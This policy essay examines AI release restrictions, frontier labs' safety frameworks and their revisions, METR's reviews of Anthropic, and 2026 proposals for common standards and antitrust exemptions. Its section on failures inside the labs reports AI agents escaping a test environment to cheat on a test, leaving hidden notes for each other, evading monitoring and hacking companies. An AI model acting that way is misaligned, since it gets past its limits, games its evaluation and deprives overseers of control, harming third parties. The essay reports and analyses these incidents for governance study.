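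The answer also depends on the baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' policies by their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, says that at the time Anthropic measured its models against the online resources of 2023, OpenAI against the tools of 2021, and Amazon against whatever was publicly available when it ran the test. If the baseline moves, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows. For example, if each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high. A fixed baseline, however, counts abilities that everyone already has as risks added by the newest model.

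Both baselines are useful, but for different decisions. A baseline fixed at a given year shows whether society needs stronger defences than it had then, while a current baseline shows whether withholding this model would prevent any harm.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of.

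### How much a delay is worth

Withholding an AI capability usually delays its spread rather than preventing it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that the cost of building the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how the largest spender reaches a capability first and smaller developers follow as training becomes more efficient.

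This suggests a simple rule. Withholding pays when

harm averted per month × months until others have the same ability > defensive and research benefit lost over that time.

Part of the loss grows with each month that defenders and researchers go without the model. But even a short delay causes some loss immediately, for instance when security teams and universities drop projects they had planned around the release. If the whole loss grew at a steady monthly rate, the length of the delay would not affect which side of the rule was larger. Because some of the loss is immediate, short delays bring little benefit relative to the loss they cause.

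In an invented example, withholding a model averts $50 million of harm a month. Withholding it also costs defenders and researchers $20 million a month, plus $120 million in abandoned projects at the start. The two cases differ only in how long the model is withheld.

| | Others catch up in 12 months | Others catch up in 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $600 million | $100 million |
| Benefit lost month by month | $240 million | $40 million |
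| Benefit lost at the start | $120 million | $120 million |
| Net effect of withholding | $240 million gain | $60 million loss |

The break-even point is four months. Short delays are realistic because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

The delay also depends on what other labs do. Suppose a rival will publish an equally able model in two months, and the next developer is a year away. A lab that withholds alone causes a net loss, but if the rival withholds too, the restriction produces the $240 million gain. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Like the race between labs, this is a reason for a common standard. But the agreement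 that makes the restriction worthwhile also alarms critics, because it leaves two companies as the only suppliers of the ability for a year.

Defenders can make a short delay worthwhile if they use it well. Toner calls the gap between the first model with an ability and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to help power grid operators improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile protective equipment. If two months of such work reduced later harm by $10 million a month for a year, it would add $120 million to the benefits and turn the $60 million loss in the example into a $60 million gain. But a lab cannot assume this will happen, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that measures of this kind work.

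The harm averted is the hardest number to estimate. A figure of $50 million a month could represent a one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of a $50 billion disaster. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the harm averted is only $5 million a month, which is less than the monthly loss, and no length of delay would justify withholding. A few years without a disaster would not show which estimate was right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical settings.

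Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard usually favours caution, because underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is persuasive for model weights, which nobody can take back once they are released. It is less persuasive for information that defenders need to prepare, because withholding it also carries risk.

### Objections to secrecy

Secrecy can deprive the people it is supposed to protect of knowledge they need to defend themselves. Supporters of restriction reply that a developer can give defenders access before everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches for cyber defence: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. The weakness of early access is that somebody has to choose which defenders get it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for selected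 organisations, important but insufficient on its own, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

Secrecy also shuts out people who might find that the danger is not real. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings.

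Shevlane proposes that outside researchers examine a closed model indirectly, for example by sending the developer an analysis program to run on it. But the developer would still decide whose program to run, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders cannot repeat experiments on them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also raises the problem of stopping such schemes from entrenching inequalities among researchers. Indirect access answers the objection only if researchers have a right to it that the lab cannot withdraw, and Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access.

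Another objection is that restriction concentrates power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Wide availability also does not always help the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly benefit the police, because the police may legally arrest people. Likewise, an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

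These examples show that openness does not guarantee equality, but not that control by a few companies is harmless. The freedom to use and modify a model without permission matters a great deal to start-ups and universities, because it lets them compete with the company that made the model or contradict its claims. Shevlane's better reply is that someone other than the developer could decide who gets access, such as a regulator or an independent body hosting many developers' models.

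One complaint about secrecy is that whoever holds a secret also decides what counts as dangerous. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that for many insiders access to classified information is the chief source of their power. The labs have considerable room to interpret their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members' policies all depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which each company has to interpret for itself. Bostrom suggested having outsiders judge hazardous research because scholars tend to favour promoting their own field. A company that sells access to a closed model has the opposite incentive, since it may profit from finding that open release is too dangerous.

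Restrictions may also have to grow harsher to keep working. As an ability gets cheaper, the authorities have to watch more people, eventually including anyone with a powerful gaming computer. Toner thinks a long-term attempt to stop the ability from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that it would lead to state control over which research and products people may share, and would prefer to put the effort into defences that work wherever an attack comes from. All three object to indefinite restrictions but see some value in a short delay.

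### Conditions for a legitimate restriction

A company needs no special justification to keep its own product private, but it does need one to seek a rule that binds other developers or to cite public safety as its reason for restricting access. The arguments above imply six conditions that such a justification should meet.

1. The restriction names a capability. Helping people with little scientific training to make a biological weapon is one that evaluators can test for. Being "advanced" is not, and neither is being useful to competitors.
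2. Somebody shows that the release would add to the risk, compared with what the likely attackers can already obtain.
3. The decision rests with an outsider who does not profit from it. A lab may hold a model back while it waits for the decision, because it can still release the model afterwards.
4. Defenders and independent researchers get access under published criteria, including those who are neither customers nor partners of the lab.
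5. The restriction expires on a set date unless the outsider renews it on fresh evidence. Once an equally able model is freely available, withholding averts almost nothing and the losses continue. For instructions to make an untreatable pathogen, renewal might go on for decades.
6. Anyone refused access can appeal to somebody other than the lab, since the lab bears little of the cost of a wrongful refusal.

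If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, the outside decision-maker and the people who hear appeals would have to see it in confidence. Outsiders can also be captured or too cautious. An expiry date on the restriction limits the damage, because those who want to extend it have to make their case again.

### What theory cannot supply

Anyone applying the rule to a real model has to measure how much the model adds to what attackers can do, and which attackers it helps. They also have to find out how long other developers take to match a withheld ability, and whether someone steals or leaks it first. The lost benefit is harder to observe, because it consists of flaws that defenders did not find and studies that researchers did not run. The value of a delay depends on how many hospitals, software makers and governments strengthened their defences before it ended.

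## The record of the standards labs wrote for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published and revised their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare what each lab promised with what it later changed. By December 2026 Anthropic was on its ninth version, Google DeepMind on its fourth and OpenAI on its second.

### The frameworks side by side

The current texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach.

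| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in trusted positions; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades oversight |
| Safeguards | Promises to keep its present protections against weapons misuse; lists stricter measures as advice to the whole industry | At the "High" level, before release; at "Critical", during development too | Recommends a security level for most thresholds; may choose specific measures only when a model gets there |
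| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a staff group; the board can reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits important facts | Where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | "As needed" |
| Changing the rules | The board approves, after consulting a trust | Leadership approves; yearly review | Internal bodies review changes, at least yearly |

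At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the frameworks give no outsider a veto. Anthropic comes closest to an outside check with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust approves the choice of reviewers and can demand a review. When the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared, the trust had not demanded a review of the August 2026 risk report.

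The labs' lists of dangers also differ. OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic does not, even though Amodei treated the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as proof that it was time for binding rules. The same commentary accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself to qualify, but still finds the omission odd.

Some thresholds are also much vaguer than others. Google's first threshold for AI research applies when AI has "substantially" sped up progress compared with the past. Anthropic's applies only when AI abilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used in training triples and training methods become three times as efficient. Together, these gains bring a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain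 of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. This test is demanding, but outsiders with the right data can dispute whether it has been met, which they could hardly do with "substantially".

### What the rewrites changed

| Rewrite | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Moved from three-monthly to six-monthly testing; stopped specifying tests in advance |
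| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests early; stopped requiring one security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covered dangers from models used inside the company | Allowed release of "high risk" models with safeguards; stopped testing for persuasion before release; added a clause about rivals |
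| Google DeepMind, 2025 to April 2026 | Added deceptive AI, manipulation, lower warning levels and protection against insiders | Nothing in its 2026 list of changes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Added regular risk reports, public goals and a route to outside review | Withdrew its unconditional promise to hold back without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Let the trust demand reviews; required disclosure of redactions | Narrowed the research threshold; let fewer employees see unredacted reports |

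The most important change came in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the think tank GovAI, Anthropic had committed in the first version to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to doing the latter alone. It argues that a lab pausing alone would lose the race to less careful ones. Anthropic dropped the promise even though it concedes that this situation, which would have justified breaking it, "has not yet arisen".

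RAND, an American research institute, rates the security of model weights from 1 to 5, based on how strong an attacker the protections can stop. For models that reach the research threshold, Anthropic thinks the industry probably needs about level 4, which would stop most state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach level 4 itself, but it plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and AI tools that search those logs for threats.

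In exchange, Anthropic now discloses more, publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of goals against which it grades itself. These documents help outsiders judge the company, but they do not stop a release. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

OpenAI's revisions show that a danger a lab has dropped from its safety standard can return when somebody else draws up the list. Its 2023 framework barred the release of any model above "medium risk" and included persuasion among the dangers to test for. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version allowed the release of "high risk" models with suitable safeguards and left political manipulation to OpenAI's terms of service. A year later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's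 law and the European Union's code of practice. The European code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's new document covers manipulation again, with its own risk tier.

### Clauses about rivals

Each framework makes some of the lab's duties depend on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

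Google can count weak safeguards on other companies' models as evidence that its own release adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security for its model weights if comparable models are no better protected.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every close competitor is careful and it does not yet match their level of care. If several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is the most likely case in a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The clause has a precedent in earlier versions, which warned that Anthropic might lower its requirements if others ignored theirs.

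A defender can appeal to marginal risk, but labs can then take turns citing each other's weak safeguards. If every lab adopted OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival, this would stop, because the most careless lab could never use the others as an excuse. Neither Google nor Anthropic has that condition.

### Laws that enforce the labs' own drafts

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover, among other subjects, thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within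 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same design. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers.

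Neither law sets the thresholds or the safeguards, so the state can punish a lab for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. This gives the lab's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The labs have also kept their legally required documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic handles statutory duties in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) describes its governance framework as applying the "relevant parts" of an approach that elsewhere goes beyond the law. A lab does not break either law merely by departing from its voluntary policy.

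Under the laws, a lab can no longer quietly drop its required framework, and an official can now demand evidence that the lab follows it. But GovAI notes that both laws built on the labs' frameworks, so the labs provided the model for the legal requirements as well as the contents of their frameworks.

### METR's checks on Anthropic

Anthropic's research threshold has had more outside scrutiny than most of these promises. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report.

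In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

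The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but unhelpful, because readers would have pictured a company some way short of its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

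METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

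The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. That range is too wide to tell whether the true figure is just above or just below two. This gives Anthropic, which interprets the data under the policy, a good deal of freedom.

Other researchers cannot easily redo the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. Without seeing the information, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a public danger or merely a trade secret.

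METR at least had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But reviewers who know the company can block publication may soften their criticism from the start, so the absence of cuts is only weak evidence of independence.

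Anthropic's own position changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces three versions of the prospectus:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already occurred in the past, and said it might "imminently" meet its research threshold.
- **10 November.** It said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not by what it had observed in current ones.

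Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why the admission appeared in one.

The consequences of this are unclear, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating them. Its strictest requirement for outside review applies once a risk report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had done so, though it was uncertain. The company can therefore have met its threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

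### Failures inside the labs

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) traces the attack to OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of the environment where the company was testing them so that they could cheat on the test. For months before the attack, the agents had been leaving notes for each other, and they also hacked a second company. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

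Anthropic had a similar failure. Its Claude models hacked three companies during tests without the monitoring and filters that the public versions have.

Testers can have a good reason to switch off a safeguard, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But they then have to keep the model away from real systems, and both companies failed to do that.

In late September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI warned at a briefing in Washington that this was part of a wider problem. Chan said that models inside the labs often had not been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not say which. He also doubted that the evaluations labs publish before a release reflect the conditions in which the models run. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder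 of Anthropic were among the pair's co-authors on a paper about automated AI research published the day before the briefing.

Their warning points to a weakness in the frameworks, which concentrate on release. A lab could follow rules like these and still have an accident before then. Google, for example, requires its safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model outside the company, though it also requires checks on some high-risk internal uses. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite did address models that misbehave inside the company. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this but objected that the sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, which makes them "not much of a commitment" in substance.

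Safeguards on public models have failed as well. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with weapons. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and, because of it, raised its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

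### Cotra's argument about evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing the labs is premature. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the labs' claims about losing control of AI are too general to audit, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A lab can report good results on a behavioural test when its training has only taught the model to pass.

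Cotra concludes that outside investigators should first produce evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that investigators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Labs could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which social and legal obstacles make difficult in private.
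- Outside scientists could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain far less than a lab's employees from going faster.
- People could judge the evaluators, so a lab would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The argument is relevant to who should write the rules. If only the lab and a few invited reviewers can see the evidence, everyone else has to accept a standard on trust, even if the people who drafted it are honest.

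METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, shows how hard this is. The public learned that the pace had roughly doubled, but did not see most of the evidence behind the estimate. Cotra (2026), who had not worked on the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on forecasts.

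Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property. The conflict with safety is harder to resolve, because detailed evidence about how AI speeds up research could help other developers speed up theirs, and Cotra's case for publication partly depends on competitors learning from what is published. A standard could require labs to publish how they monitor their agents, which is easier to defend than publishing how they train them, and let an independent body examine the training methods in confidence.

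### The labs' reply

The labs can fairly answer that much of this evidence comes from them. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins and the gap in its filters. Anthropic also gave METR data that no law required it to share, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei wants every frontier lab to admit such evaluators.

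OpenAI and Anthropic also both reported slowing a stage of training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and argues that this puts pressure on competitors. He says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice.

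These acts went against the labs' immediate interests, which is evidence that the frameworks are more than advertising. Some are stronger evidence than others. Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public before OpenAI's part in it became known, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Anthropic's disclosure of the filter gap is better evidence of candour, because the company found that failure itself. Outsiders can confirm that a company paused training, but they cannot easily measure the revenue it says it gave up. Each delay was also at the discretion of the people who decided on it.

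### Motives and undisclosed failures

Published documents are good evidence of what a lab promised, when it changed the wording and which failures it has admitted, but not of why it acted. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its "ASL-3" security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. That may be right, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time might have made the same change and given the same explanation. Only internal records or testimony could show whether that happened here.

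Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July 2026, so that AI would not trigger it if overall progress stayed level or slowed. Four months later, it declared the threshold met. This is a reason not to assume that a lab narrows a threshold to delay declaring it met.

Documents also omit failures that nobody has reported. A lab with few published incidents may have had few, searched less carefully, or disclosed less. Sometimes the lab does not know about a failure either. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged notes for months before the break-in, and Anthropic's filters had a gap for most of a year.

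## The 2026 proposals for common standards and the charge of forming a cartel

A lab's own safety framework does not bind a careless rival. In 2026 the labs' leaders proposed rules that would also cover their competitors. Some of these plans would put the government in charge. Others would require the labs to agree among themselves, perhaps on how fast to develop AI. American antitrust law may forbid such agreements. AI companies asked for an exemption from that law, and critics replied that the companies wanted permission to form a cartel.

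### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who drafts | Trigger | Whom it binds | Who checks | Sanction | Small firms and open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Congress, from Anthropic's draft | Computing power used in training | Any developer above the threshold | A government agency, or private testers it licenses | Government can block or reverse a release | Smaller models escape testing; developers of advanced models must protect their weights |
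| OpenAI, June | Governments | Left largely to policymakers | Frontier developers | New institutions, mostly still to be built | For governments to decide | OpenAI later signed the July letter for open weights |
| Hassabis, July | An industry body under federal supervision | Benchmark scores | Developers of models above the line | The industry body | FINRA, the brokers' regulator it copies, can fine and expel members | Exempts weaker models, including those of most start-ups and universities |
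| Amodei, September and November | Companies with government support, then Congress | Work at the frontier | Frontier companies | Embedded evaluators and auditors | None until Congress acts | Aimed at frontier companies only |
| Planned body of three labs | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Reportedly no government oversight | Under negotiation | Under negotiation |
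| White House Accord, September | The White House and six companies | Signature | The six companies | Boards and auditors | None, because it is voluntary | Non-signatories owe nothing |

Amodei's June plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the government the largest role. An outside tester would examine each model above the threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects as the tester. The government could block a release only because of those four dangers, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

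Amodei would require companies that develop advanced models to protect the weights with strong security, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. A law that copied this requirement without an exception would effectively ban open weights for the models it covered, though Amodei denies having advocated such a ban. Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse a release. It could not do this once weights had been downloaded, so a regulator would have reason to be stricter with open models from the start.

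OpenAI had published its own plan, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, eight days earlier. It says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the plan covers the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the assessing institutions. If Congress enacted only the override, California and New York could lose their laws and get nothing in return. On 21 September, OpenAI also called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

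By then Amodei had gone further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had given it. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay sets out three steps:

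1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who verify that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

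In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help. He now described the second step as governments and industry working together on the pace, whereas the September text had described companies coordinating. The change matters legally because a company that obeys a speed limit set by Congress has not made an agreement with its competitors.

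The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, contains no legally binding limit of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and noted that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the audits and asked who would audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

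Even when the government writes the standards, the labs may see the draft before the public does. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the White House reportedly sent frontier labs its draft of voluntary release standards for comment in July, while the public had seen no draft by the end of the month. Officials need the labs' technical advice, but they could have asked universities, start-ups and open-source developers for theirs at the same time.

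### What competitors may not agree on now

Under the per se rule in American antitrust law, courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

Public safety is a weak defence under either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. A lab that agreed with its rivals to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

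| What labs might do | Current law | Under the Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Lawful | No change |
| Labs jointly ask Congress for a safety law | Lawful | No change |
| Labs warn one another about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Probably often lawful, but company lawyers are cautious | Lawful if done in good faith and exclusively for security |
| Labs agree to delay a release or limit training | Risky, since a court could treat it as restricting output | Lawful if exclusively for security, after notice to the Justice Department |
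| Labs fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal | Illegal |

The case for an exemption rests on the third and fourth rows. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that researchers who find a danger in their own model often need to contact another lab within days, while company lawyers need time to study the facts and cannot be sure that the contact is legal. Official advice from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance.

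The article's main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. American labs accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. Each American lab sees only its own part of such a campaign, so the labs would have to compare account details and usage patterns to recognise it. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He also testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six.

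Sharing those details would not be enough if several labs had equally capable models. If only one lab limited its model to trusted users, a Chinese developer could distil a rival's model instead. All the labs would have to limit access together, which looks much more like restricting output. Government testing could also require coordination. An executive order asks labs for a voluntary 30-day review before release, but a lab that thought 90 days safer might offer the longer review only if its competitors did too.

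Nicholas Felstead had made a similar case before the bill existed. His *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less worried. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the labs have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

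Much of the evidence that the law deters cooperation comes from labs, their industry group or people who favour the exemption. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, wrote the Just Security article. They accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. A company that would rather not help a competitor can also use legal risk as an excuse. But even if the labs' lawyers are wrong about the law, their caution can still prevent a useful warning.

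### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks presented the bill as a way to fight Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) also put distillation first. The bill's text covers much more than espionage and distillation.

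The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk. They are theft or hostile use by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system; self-improvement that could lead to any of these; and vulnerability to break-ins. For these risks, the bill would work as follows:

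- Two or more companies could share information or help one another, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of security. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it.
- Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
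- If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. "Exclusive" allows for an insubstantial part of an action to have another purpose.
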